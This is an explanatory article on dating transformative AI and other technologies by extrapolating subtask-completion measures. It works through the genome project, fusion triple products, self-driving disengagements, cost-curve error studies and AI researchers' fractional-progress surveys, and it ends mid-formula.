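# Forecasting when a transformative technology will arrive from the rate at which its subtasks are completed

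## What is being inferred when completed subtasks are used to date a technology?

Technological forecasting means estimating what future technologies will do and when they will exist. One widely used technique is trend extrapolation. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes it as fitting a line or curve to historical data, then extending that curve into the future. The data usually describe something that already exists, such as the speed of computer chips.

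Some forecasters use the same technique to date a technology that does not exist yet. They divide it into subtasks and measure how many of these, or how hard a subtask, people or machines can already complete. They then fit a trend to that measure and forecast the date when it will reach a chosen level. Most current examples forecast when AI systems will be able to do most of the work that people do.

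Forecasters can also get a date by asking experts or by extrapolating inputs. Experts' answers vary a lot with the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, cites a 2023 survey whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* extrapolates inputs by projecting investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress towards an estimate of the computing power that a transformative AI model would need. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolating past capabilities is not enough, and that forecasters should also reason from what makes a task hard, such as how much training data exists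 for it and how difficult it is to get feedback on it.

### The terms

The target technology is the capability whose arrival the forecaster wants to date. A subtask is a piece of the work that someone can check separately. The completion measure is the number the forecaster tracks over time, and the threshold is the value at which the forecaster says the target technology has arrived. All four are easy to specify for a project to sequence a genome, where the measure is the share of the sequence read and the threshold is close to 100%.

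For AI, even the target takes some work to state. Many forecasts aim at transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines this roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he adds a more detailed version, which any one of three things would satisfy:

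- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- A technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

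Karnofsky notes that neither version strictly implies the other. The concept is also deliberately looser than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches the full range of human abilities, because a system could transform the world while lacking many of them.

Other writers have used "transformative AI" for smaller changes. *Defining Unpacking Transformative AI* points out that some people mean a change on the scale of electricity or the internet, and others one on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy published a separate note clarifying that it meant the very large kind. Here the term always has that larger sense. Forecasts that use different senses of the term are about different events, so trend data can't reconcile them.

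### Two families of completion measure

A forecaster can track the fraction of a fixed list of subtasks that is done, or the longest or hardest task that can be done, and each measure has its own problems.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example of the fixed list. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, takes ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human cognition, and gives each ability 10% of the score. On this measure, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Karnofsky's test about wages also uses a fixed list, in which the items are the jobs of 2016, the weights are wages, and the threshold is one half. Fixing the year matters because if new jobs could join the list as old ones dropped off it, the fraction might never rise.

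Estimating how much of a technology is complete requires choosing how to combine the scores for its subtasks. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes GPT-5's marks for reasoning, which are 100 for deduction, theory of mind and planning, 50 for induction and 0 for adapting to unstated rules. The ordinary average of these five marks is 70. Their geometric mean, which multiplies the marks together and takes the fifth root, is reported as 5.5. (Strictly it should be zero. The reported figure requires a tiny number in place of the zero mark, and 0.0001 reproduces it.) The two results differ only because the ordinary average lets strength in one subtask make up for weakness in another, while the geometric mean stays low if any subtask's mark is close to zero.

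An average can also hide a subtask that has no trend at all. A straight line through the two overall scores from Hendrycks and colleagues would reach 100% within about four years of GPT-5, but both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. The line contains no information about when that zero will become a ten. (They draw no such line themselves, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of abilities alongside the total.)

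The other family of methods uses no list of subtasks and instead measures the longest or hardest task a system can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, tracks an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs to do them. A measure like this has no upper limit, so it can keep growing after any particular test has become too easy, but it also has no natural endpoint, so the forecaster has to get a threshold from somewhere else. It also assumes that tasks can be placed on a single scale of difficulty, so that a system that can do eight-hour tasks can generally do one-hour tasks too.

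Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on which of the two families is used. Suppose a list has ten tasks, which take a person 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on up to 512 minutes, and the longest task a machine can do doubles every year. The machine then completes one more task each year, so the fraction done rises linearly, by ten percentage points a year, while the length of the longest task grows exponentially. After five tasks the machine is halfway through the list, but its longest task, at 16 minutes, is only 3% as long as the last one on the list.

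### From a measure to a date

Two formulas cover the simplest cases. Let f be the fraction done so far.

If the work has gone on for T years at a constant rate, the rate is f/T per year and the amount left is 1 − f. Dividing the second by the first gives

time left = T/f − T.

The research group AI Impacts does this calculation in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI). It takes researchers' estimates of how far their fields have come, the kind that the economist Robin Hanson began collecting in 2012, and turns them into dates.

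If instead the fraction done doubles every D years, then after t more years it will be f × 2^(t/D). Setting that equal to 1 and solving for t gives

time left = D × log₂(1/f).

The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. For a longest-task measure, the ratio of the threshold to the current value replaces 1/f in the formula. If the longest task takes one hour and the threshold is 64 hours, six doublings remain.

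A project that is 10% done after 10 years needs 10/0.1 − 10 = 90 more years at a constant rate. If the fraction done instead doubles every two years, the project needs 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 more years.

| | Constant rate | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Five years ago | 5% | 1.8% |
| Now | 10% | 10% |
| In two years | 12% | 20% |
| In five years | 15% | 57% |
| Finished | in 90 years | in 6.6 years |

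Both columns show the same progress today but different progress in earlier years, so a forecaster needs records from those years, not just today's figure of 10%, to tell them apart. The two forecasts are also sensitive to different errors. If the true figure today is 5%, the constant-rate forecast rises from 90 years to 190, while the doubling forecast rises by one doubling time, from 6.6 years to 8.6. An error in the doubling time affects the doubling forecast more. With 10% complete and D = 4, that forecast is 13.3 years, twice the original.

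### The four premises

Everything above is arithmetic about a measure. To get from there to a statement about when a technology will arrive, the forecaster needs four premises:

1. The subtasks represent the target technology.
2. The trend in the completion measure keeps its form until it reaches the threshold.
3. The forecaster knows where the threshold is.
4. Crossing the threshold delivers the technology.

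A forecast of the measure itself depends only on the premise about the trend. This premise is also the easiest to test early, because a forecaster can hide the last few years of data, predict them, and compare. Tsai and colleagues found 25 studies since 1990 that met their criteria for a review of such methods, and all of them checked their forecasts against held-back data. A good result on this test is evidence about the trend, but it doesn't show whether the trend has anything to do with the technology.

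**Do the subtasks represent the target?** People tend to list subtasks that are easy to state clearly and score, but the real job may include a lot that isn't. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tasks rarely come with automatic scoring and often involve other agents, limited resources, changing circumstances and a need for high reliability. The effect on the forecast depends on the missing subtasks. If they are harder but performance on them improves at the same pace, the target arrives a fixed number of doublings later. If performance on them improves more slowly, or hasn't started to improve, the trend in the measured subtasks puts no upper limit on the delay. The list may also include more than the target requires. AI Impacts notes that some subfields that matter for human-level AI may not exist yet, but also that human-level performance in a few subfields might be enough for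 people to call the result AGI.

The trend may not keep its form, since growth could slow down, speed up or stop. A good exponential fit so far does not rule out a ceiling, because a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off, looks much like an exponential early on. Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. There may still be other reasons to expect a change. For the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues think that training systems specifically to act as agents, and eventually using AI to do AI research, would be more likely to speed the trend up, whereas limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down.

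**Does the forecaster know the threshold?** Nobody needs a theory to say roughly what "finished" means for a genome, but a forecaster does need one for AI. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk, gives the example of perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity has followed a trend that is easy to extend, but nobody could have said in advance which score would correspond to which level of chess. The page concludes that extending the trend doesn't help to date dangerous AI. That seems too strong for measures whose values mean something in human terms, such as the length of the tasks an AI can handle, because people can argue about what a worker who can handle month-long tasks could do, but not about a perplexity score in the same way.

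The required time horizon still has to be argued for. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a scenario project about rapid AI progress, explicitly separates the question of what time horizon an AI system needs to match a company's best programmers at far greater speed from the question of when systems will reach that horizon. Kwa and colleagues choose one month, or 167 working hours, for a different target, AI that could produce large economic value or do catastrophic harm on its own. They reason that an AI that beat most experts given a month to work would surpass humans at things like founding companies and making discoveries, and that a month is about when a new employee starts to be useful. Both reasons are reasonable, but neither is a measurement of the horizon needed, and the trend data can't provide that measurement.

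**Does crossing the threshold deliver the technology?** Even if the list of subtasks is complete and each threshold is right, the pieces still have to work together. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI system with a score of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. The missing ability is a bottleneck, a subtask that limits the whole system however well it does on the others. A forecaster who had set the threshold at 90% would announce that the technology had arrived even though the system couldn't remember its work.

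A capability can also exist before it changes society. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: the first system with the capability, its use in widely available products and workflows, and measurable effects on society. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. That lag may be a poor guide to AI, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months).

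The definition of the target determines how much of this gap a forecast has to cover. Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI requires an actual transition, so a forecast that uses it has to cover all three stages. The clause about jobs and wages in his detailed definition concerns only what AI systems could do, so the first stage is enough. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

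## What does the record of earlier technologies show?

### The Human Genome Project

The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts technologies by extending exponential trends, and one of his favourite examples is the Human Genome Project. The project began in 1990 and aimed to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years. Kurzweil (2007) recalls that sceptics expected it to fail because it had finished only 1% of the work halfway through the 15 years. He answers that seven more doublings turn 1% into 100%, and that this "is exactly what happened".

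Under the constant-rate formula from the previous section, a project that is 1% done after 7.5 years needs another 742 years. If the finished share instead doubles every year, the project needs another 6.6 years and finishes in late 2004. The project announced completion in April 2003, so the doubling forecast was off by less than two years and the constant-rate forecast by more than seven centuries. If we compare only these two curves, Kurzweil is clearly right.

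His description of the path is less accurate. The table compares what the project's members reported at the time with a yearly doubling from 1% in spring 1998, the project's halfway point.

| Date | Doubling yearly from 1% | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1999 | 3% | 1 billion letters, about a third |
| Spring 2000 | 4% | 2 billion letters, about two thirds |
| May 2000 | 4% | 85% |
| June 2000 | 5% | about 90%, as a rough draft |
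| October 2001 | 11% | 1.75 billion letters in finished form, nearly 60% |
| April 2003 | 32% | about 92% in finished form |

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2000) announced the second billion letters four months after the first. The figure for May comes from the Sanger Institute's *Public Consortium Launches Final Phase of Human Genome Sequencing* (2000), the figure for June from the National Human Genome Research Institute, and the count for October 2001 from a conference report by Wixon (2001), *Meeting Highlights*. The figures up to June 2000 are for draft sequence, which had gaps and ambiguities, so they overstate the project's progress. But even the stricter count of finished letters in October 2001 was five times what yearly doubling predicts. No single doubling time describes this record, because the amount of sequence rose sharply between 1998 and 2000 and cleaning it up then took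 three more years.

The Human Genome Project had only 1% of its sequence in 1998 because it had spent its first years mostly on other work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes an early phase of building the biological, instrumental and computing tools for sequencing at scale, with pilot studies from 1996 and a ramp-up in 1998. The early goals were largely about maps of the genome, and *The Human Genome Project*, an account from the mid-1990s, reports that scientists had met or exceeded most of them, all under budget. One genetic map, with almost 6,000 markers, was finished more than a year early. The sceptics were wrong to treat the 1% as a sign of failure, because the project had barely started sequencing. A doubling forecast from the same 1% has the same weakness, even though its date is much closer to the right one.

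The planners' own forecast was more accurate than either curve. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *U.S. Human Genome Project 5-Year Research Goals 1998-2003* records that their plan called for a draft of 90% of the genome by 2001 and a complete sequence by 2003. They met both dates. They credited the new schedule to better technology, lessons from the pilot projects, and the work of partners abroad.

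### Money, competition and cost

It is hard to say how much of the late rise came from spending. American funding for the project rose from $304 million in 1998 to $361 million in 2000, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an increase of only 19% over the two years in which most of the draft appeared. But the total does not reflect a shift within the budget. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Budget* explains that human sequencing took a small fraction of the often-quoted $3 billion, and that the rest paid for work such as research on other organisms, new technologies and ethics. Managers could therefore multiply the money for sequencing without changing the total much. The whole working draft cost an estimated $250 million worldwide.

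They also had a rival in Celera Genomics, a company that launched its own effort to sequence the genome in 1998. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* says that the public project had sequenced less than 15% of the genome in 11 years before competition from Celera spurred a large increase in resources. The dates fit this account. In 1999 the public consortium moved its draft forward again, from 2001 to spring 2000, and both sides announced their results on the same day in June 2000. The National Human Genome Research Institute attributed the earlier date to experience from the pilots. Both explanations could be true, and there is no good way to tell how much each factor contributed, because nobody can rerun the project without Celera.

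The contribution of falling costs is easier to see. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Research Goals* lists the project's goal as sequencing 500 million letters a year at less than 25 cents each, and its result by November 2002 as more than 1,400 million a year at less than 9 cents each. At those prices, both quantities cost about $125 million a year, so roughly the same money bought 2.8 times as much sequence.

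A curve of completed work combines factors that can change separately, so extrapolating it requires assumptions about each one. A forecaster who extended the genome curve in 1998 was implicitly forecasting that managers would move money into sequencing and that the cost per letter of DNA would keep falling.

### Why the genome suits the method, and where it stops doing so

Sequencing the human genome is close to an ideal case for this kind of forecast. Researchers knew roughly how many letters there were, so the fraction completed had a clear meaning. One letter was much like another, so they could be counted, and sixteen centres could work on different stretches at the same time. The cost per letter fell as the work went on.

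But the letters weren't all equally hard to sequence. No machine can read a human chromosome from end to end, so, as *Beyond the Human Genome Project* explains, researchers read short pieces and join them where they overlap. This works badly in long repetitive stretches, where many of the pieces look the same. The National Human Genome Research Institute (2003) allowed for this by defining "finished" to permit gaps only in regions that the technology of the time could not reliably resolve. *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* says that the project set out to sequence about 90% of the genome, and that the repetitive rest was still the hardest part of the field years later.

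About 8% of the human genome was still missing in 2003, and Nurk and colleagues filled it in only in 2022. Going from 92% to 100% is about an eighth of a doubling, so a forecaster who assumed that the completed share doubled every year would have expected it to take six weeks, but it took 19 years. Some of that delay must reflect lower effort, since the Human Genome Project had ended and the missing parts contained few known genes, but researchers also needed methods that didn't exist in 2003.

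Medicine was slower too. In the same talk, Kurzweil said that drugs to block the fat insulin receptor gene, which had kept mice slim, would reach patients in five to ten years. None had by 2017, when that period ended. He also praised torcetrapib, a Pfizer heart drug that had done well in early trials, but a footnote to the published talk records that Pfizer had already halted it because too many patients in the treatment group died. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, an opinion piece hostile to Kurzweil, quotes Nicholas Wade of *The New York Times*, who wrote in 2010, ten years after the draft, that medicine had yet to see much of the promised benefit. This is evidence of a delay, but it doesn't show that the benefits would never come. Still, a forecaster could have used the amount of DNA sequenced to predict the sequence's completion well, but would have been badly wrong using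 it to predict better medicine.

### Fusion

Fusion researchers have had a completion measure for much longer than AI researchers. A fusion reactor has to keep its fuel dense enough and hot enough for long enough to release more energy than it takes in. The Lawson criteria are the combinations of density, temperature and time that achieve a given energy gain. Multiplying density, temperature and confinement time, which is roughly how long the fuel holds its heat, gives the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, compiled the values that experiments have reached. The table gives some of them for tokamaks, the ring-shaped magnetic machines that have long led the field.

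| Date | Machine | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2027, projected | SPARC | about 6 × 10²¹ |
| 2039, projected | ITER | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

Between 1969 and 1995 the best value rose almost 40,000-fold, doubling every 20 months. That is faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip is usually said to double every two years. The rise then stopped, and thirty years later no tokamak had beaten the TFTR result.

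Suppose a forecaster had taken ITER's projected value, 7.4 × 10²¹, as the threshold. Extending the trend from 1969 to 1984 would have given a date of 1991, and extending the trend from 1969 to 1995 would have given about 2000. A more careful forecaster might have noticed that growth had slowed and fitted only the years from 1984 to 1995, when the doubling time was four years, which would have given 2008. ITER is now scheduled to reach that value in 2039, four years later than previously planned. SPARC, a smaller machine from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, may come close sooner, but its projected date is still 19 years after the most cautious forecast.

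The stall doesn't show that fusion hit a physical limit. JET ran new campaigns with reactor fuel in 2021 and 2023, but Wurzel and Hsu point out that these weren't designed to set records for gain or the triple product. Large advances in tokamaks now depend on new machines that take decades to fund and build. Fusion differs from the genome in this respect, because several small tokamaks can't replace a large one, whereas another laboratory could always take another stretch of DNA.

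The triple product is also an imperfect guide to energy gain. Density and confinement time can make up for each other, but temperature can't make up for either of them. The MagLIF experiment has passed 10²¹, higher than any tokamak so far, but its temperature was much too low for that value to mean breakeven. In 1997 JET achieved the highest energy gain of any tokamak, even though its triple product was below the record.

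Laser fusion is a similar case. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California released 1.5 times as much fusion energy as its lasers delivered, in the first controlled fusion experiment to pass breakeven. By April 2025 it had reached 4.13 times. The triple product falls in the facility's best shots because the burning fuel blows itself apart sooner, and Wurzel and Hsu stop using the measure for laser fusion beyond ignition.

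These results do not amount to a power station, and the gain figure leaves out the electricity that the lasers draw from the grid. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) describes the Lawson criterion as one of many equally important factors in whether a type of fusion becomes commercially viable. Forecasting a date for fusion electricity therefore requires trends for those other factors as well.

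### Self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's roads must tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles how far the cars drove and how often a person had to take over, which the department calls a disengagement. Google's cars, which later became Waymo's, averaged about 1,200 miles per disengagement in the first report, which ran to November 2015, about 5,000 in 2016, and about 30,000 in 2020. The average doubled roughly every 13 months over that period, close to the rate Kurzweil gives for the genome. In 2021, when Waymo was expanding its tests in San Francisco, it fell to about 8,000.

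Harder streets are a more likely explanation than worse software, but then the earlier rise may also have depended partly on where the cars drove. Companies choose the roads and have some freedom in deciding which takeovers to report. Also, a disengagement isn't a crash, and nobody could have said in 2015 how many miles between disengagements would be enough to safely remove the driver.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By early 2026 it was selling driverless rides in several American cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Brin's forecast was about three years early if the target was a driverless taxi in some cities. A car that can drive itself wherever a person can still hadn't arrived, despite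 a decade of large gains in the measure.

### Testing trends on many technologies at once

Three cases can't show how often trends continue. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tried to find out with 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, each with between 10 and 39 years of data. Their measure of progress was the cost of one unit after inflation. They compared six laws from earlier research:

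| Law | What the cost of a unit depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time: the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year |
| Wright | Total production so far: the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time this doubles |
| Wright, lagged | The same, with a delay of one year |
| Goddard | Production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total production so far and production in the current year |
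| Nordhaus | Time and total production so far |

They tested the laws with hindcasts, the tests on held-back data described earlier, and ran one from every possible starting year for each technology.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. Nordhaus's law fitted the past well but forecast badly, a sign of overfitting, and was left out of the final comparison. The remaining laws differed little, and how predictable the technology was mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, started fairly high and grew by about 0.025 for each year ahead. Using data up to 2009, the study forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

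Moore's and Wright's laws perform alike for a simple reason, which the economist Devendra Sahal had suggested earlier. Suppose cost falls exponentially with time, as

cost = B × e^(−mt),

and total production grows exponentially, as

production = A × e^(gt).

Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

cost = B × (production/A)^(−m/g),

which is Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially for nearly all their technologies, so the two laws made nearly the same forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that when one law produces a large error, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

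If production stops growing exponentially, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly, whereas Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues say that their data contain too few such cases to settle which prediction is right. Forecasters need that evidence because a trend that held while investment grew rapidly may not hold once investment levels off.

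### How fast the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how uncertain a forecast of this kind should be. Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n is a random shock. The usual approach draws a straight line through all the data and assumes that the cost returns to the line after a bad year. In a random walk it doesn't return. Each shock moves the starting point for every later year, so a forecaster should start from the latest value and add the average yearly change for each year ahead.

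Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. The shocks between now and the target date accumulate, and the forecaster has only an estimate of the drift. If the estimate uses m yearly changes and the forecast looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks. The τ comes from the accumulating shocks. The τ²/m comes from the error in the drift, which adds up year after year. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate the size of the shocks, and it is close to 1 when the record is long. Taking square roots gives the typical error as a multiple of an ordinary yearly shock:

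| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes in the record | 16 yearly changes in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The two error terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the trend, and the error grows almost in proportion to the length of the forecast. A ten-year forecast based on five years of data is well past that point.

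Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years from six years of data at a time. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They could account for the difference by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. With that change, a single formula described the errors across technologies as different as milk and transistors. They found no clear bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although they had much less data.

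Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. The cost of sequencing DNA fell faster than any other in the data, halving about every ten months, but an ordinary yearly shock could more than double the cost or cut it by more than half.

These are errors in cost, but someone forecasting a date needs errors in years. Dividing the error in the logarithm of the cost by the yearly drift gives a rough conversion. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, a fall of about 10% a year and a typical yearly shock of 15%. Their full formula, including the carry-over, gives a typical error of a factor of two in the price ten years ahead, which is about seven years of progress at 10% a year. So a forecaster who expected solar panels to reach some price in ten years could easily have been seven years out, even with a long record and no change in the underlying trend.

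Fast-moving technologies have far bigger errors in cost than slow ones, but the same conversion gives them errors in years that are no bigger, because their shocks are larger roughly in proportion to their speed.

### Which technologies are in the data

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, because they wanted to study technologies that improve. The 13 included crude oil, motor gasoline, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide which to remove, so their hindcasts relied partly on information that a forecaster midway through the record would not have had. Nuclear power would have been a useful test, because experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

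Farmer and Lafond also repeated the analysis many times with a random half of the technologies removed, and the results barely changed. This shows that the results don't depend on a few unusual cases, but the check can't reveal a bias that all the remaining technologies share.

Nagy and colleagues also applied an earlier filter. They included every series they could find that had at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures. Products that companies abandoned after a few years don't have such a record, and neither does anything that never reached the market. Fusion power, for example, could not have entered the database at any point in the past fifty years. Nagy and colleagues argue that pooling many independent datasets makes biases random instead of systematic. That is a good argument about measurement errors, but it doesn't work for missing failures, because those are all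 missing for the same reason.

The filter makes extrapolation look more accurate than it is, by an unknown amount, and the errors researchers have found are not all in the same direction. Tsai and colleagues describe a comparison of expert judgement and trend models on six energy technologies, in which every method underestimated how fast costs would fall. They also describe a test in which a model fitted to transistor counts up to 2014 gave ranges that contained all the values up to 2018.

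All of these studies are about how the cost or performance of a product changes once people are already making it, so they don't test forecasts of when a new product will first appear. Solar panels, for example, were expensive in 1980 but already existed, so a forecaster only had to predict their later cost. To test forecasts of arrival dates in the same way, researchers would need a collection of technologies that did not exist when the forecasts were made, including those that never arrived. Each would need a measure and a threshold that someone had written down in advance.

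*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* comes closer to that question. It examines the breakthrough technologies that *MIT Technology Review* picked and finds the forecasts poor. It suggests that the magazine may have paid too much attention to new science, and recommends watching for rapid, long-running improvement in components such as microprocessors and memory chips, since such improvement often makes new products economically feasible. This advice favours trend data, but the magazine's failures don't test trend extrapolation, because the magazine did not use it.

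## What do estimates of the fraction already done imply?

AI has nothing like a count of DNA letters, so the first forecasts based on the fraction done had to rely on researchers' judgement. The practice goes back to Hanson's 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate*. Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most was a system that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences true and 8% relevant to the main event.

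Hanson guessed that in twenty years his field had come 5–10% of the way from where it had started to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At a constant rate, the rest would take between 180 and 380 years. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

Until 2017 he asked the same question of about 15 researchers he met at talks and workshops. The table gives some of their answers and the time that would be left at a constant rate of progress.

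| Field | Who answered | Progress in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | 0 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
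| Explanations humans can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

To get one date from these answers, a forecaster has to decide which fields must reach human level. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches that level, which gives 372 years from 2020. (An answer of 5% in 2012, after 20 years of work, implies 400 years in total, so 380 remained in 2012 and 372 in 2020.) If every field had to reach human level, the same answers would imply thousands of years.

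Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they could define a field in hindsight by whatever had gone well and report great progress in it. The rule prevents that bias, but it also leaves out any field less than twenty years old.

Nine people also said whether progress was speeding up. Three saw no change, four saw acceleration and two saw a slowdown. The summary of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one report of acceleration, but the table lists four. All four reports date from 2014 or later, and three of those people said the acceleration had occurred within the last five years. Everyone who answered in 2012 saw no acceleration.

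### A larger survey gives much shorter times

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question. Each researcher named the area they had worked in longest. They then estimated how much of the distance the area had already covered between where it was when they started and where software would have roughly human-level abilities "at the tasks studied in this area".

Of the 111 people who answered, AI Impacts excluded four who had put the fraction already done in their area at 100% or more. It applied the constant-rate formula to each of the remaining 107 answers and took the median.

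| Group | Answers | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |
| Hanson's respondents | about 15 | 372 |

The overall median is a tenth of the median from Hanson's respondents, and experience clearly explains some of the difference. AI Impacts offers two explanations for the effect of experience. Progress may have accelerated, in which case veterans are averaging over slow years that newcomers never saw, or newcomers may be overestimating the progress they have seen. If progress did accelerate and the acceleration continues, even the newcomers' dates are too late, but if newcomers are overestimating progress, the veterans' dates are the better guide.

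Suppose that a newcomer with five years in a field and a veteran with 25 agree on every fact about its history. Acceleration could make the veteran's implied time at most five times the newcomer's, and only if all of the field's progress came in the last five years, so that the veteran spread the same progress over five times as many years. Counted from 2016, the medians for the least and most experienced groups were 28 and 146 years, a ratio of just over five. With these illustrative careers, acceleration could therefore account for nearly the whole gap only if almost nothing had happened before the newcomers arrived. That is an extreme assumption, though not an absurd one for 2016, a few years into the boom in deep learning. Newcomers probably also choose fields that are already doing well.

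Experience can't explain why Hanson's respondents gave longer times than the eight people in the 2016 survey who had at least as many years of experience. The groups came from different fields, since the 2016 survey covered only machine learning researchers and included nobody from analogical reasoning or knowledge representation. Most of Hanson's answers were also given earlier, and he used his own rule for defining a field. With only eight people in one group and about 15 in the other, chance could also explain much of the difference.

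The 2016 answers aren't entirely coherent either. People who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied a median of 32 years, and people who named something narrower, such as robotics, implied 44. That is the wrong way round if human-level machine learning includes human-level performance in each of its parts. (AI Impacts reports 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones, which add up to more than the 107 it used, so these two medians deserve less trust.)

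### Tasks and occupations

The 2016 survey also asked directly when there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2056, the same year the fractional estimates imply. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the same people gave both sets of answers and the fractional median depends on how many veterans are in the sample. AI Impacts adds that other ways of asking about the date gave less consistent answers.

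Forecasts differ especially widely depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. In the 2023 survey that the RAND report cites, the median date by which machines would be able to do every task was 2047, while the median date for every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date shouldn't be 69 years after the first. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines would be able to do, not whether employers would use them.

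One plausible explanation is that people overlook the parts of a job that nobody lists when they think about its tasks, but include them when they think about the job as a whole. If so, a question about fractional progress will produce early dates when it is worded in terms of tasks. The 2016 question was worded this way, defining human level as ability at the tasks that researchers in the area study.

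### The assumption about acceleration matters most

If the pace of progress doubles every d years, and a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in the last T years, then

time left = d × log₂(1 + (2^(T/d) − 1)/f) − T.

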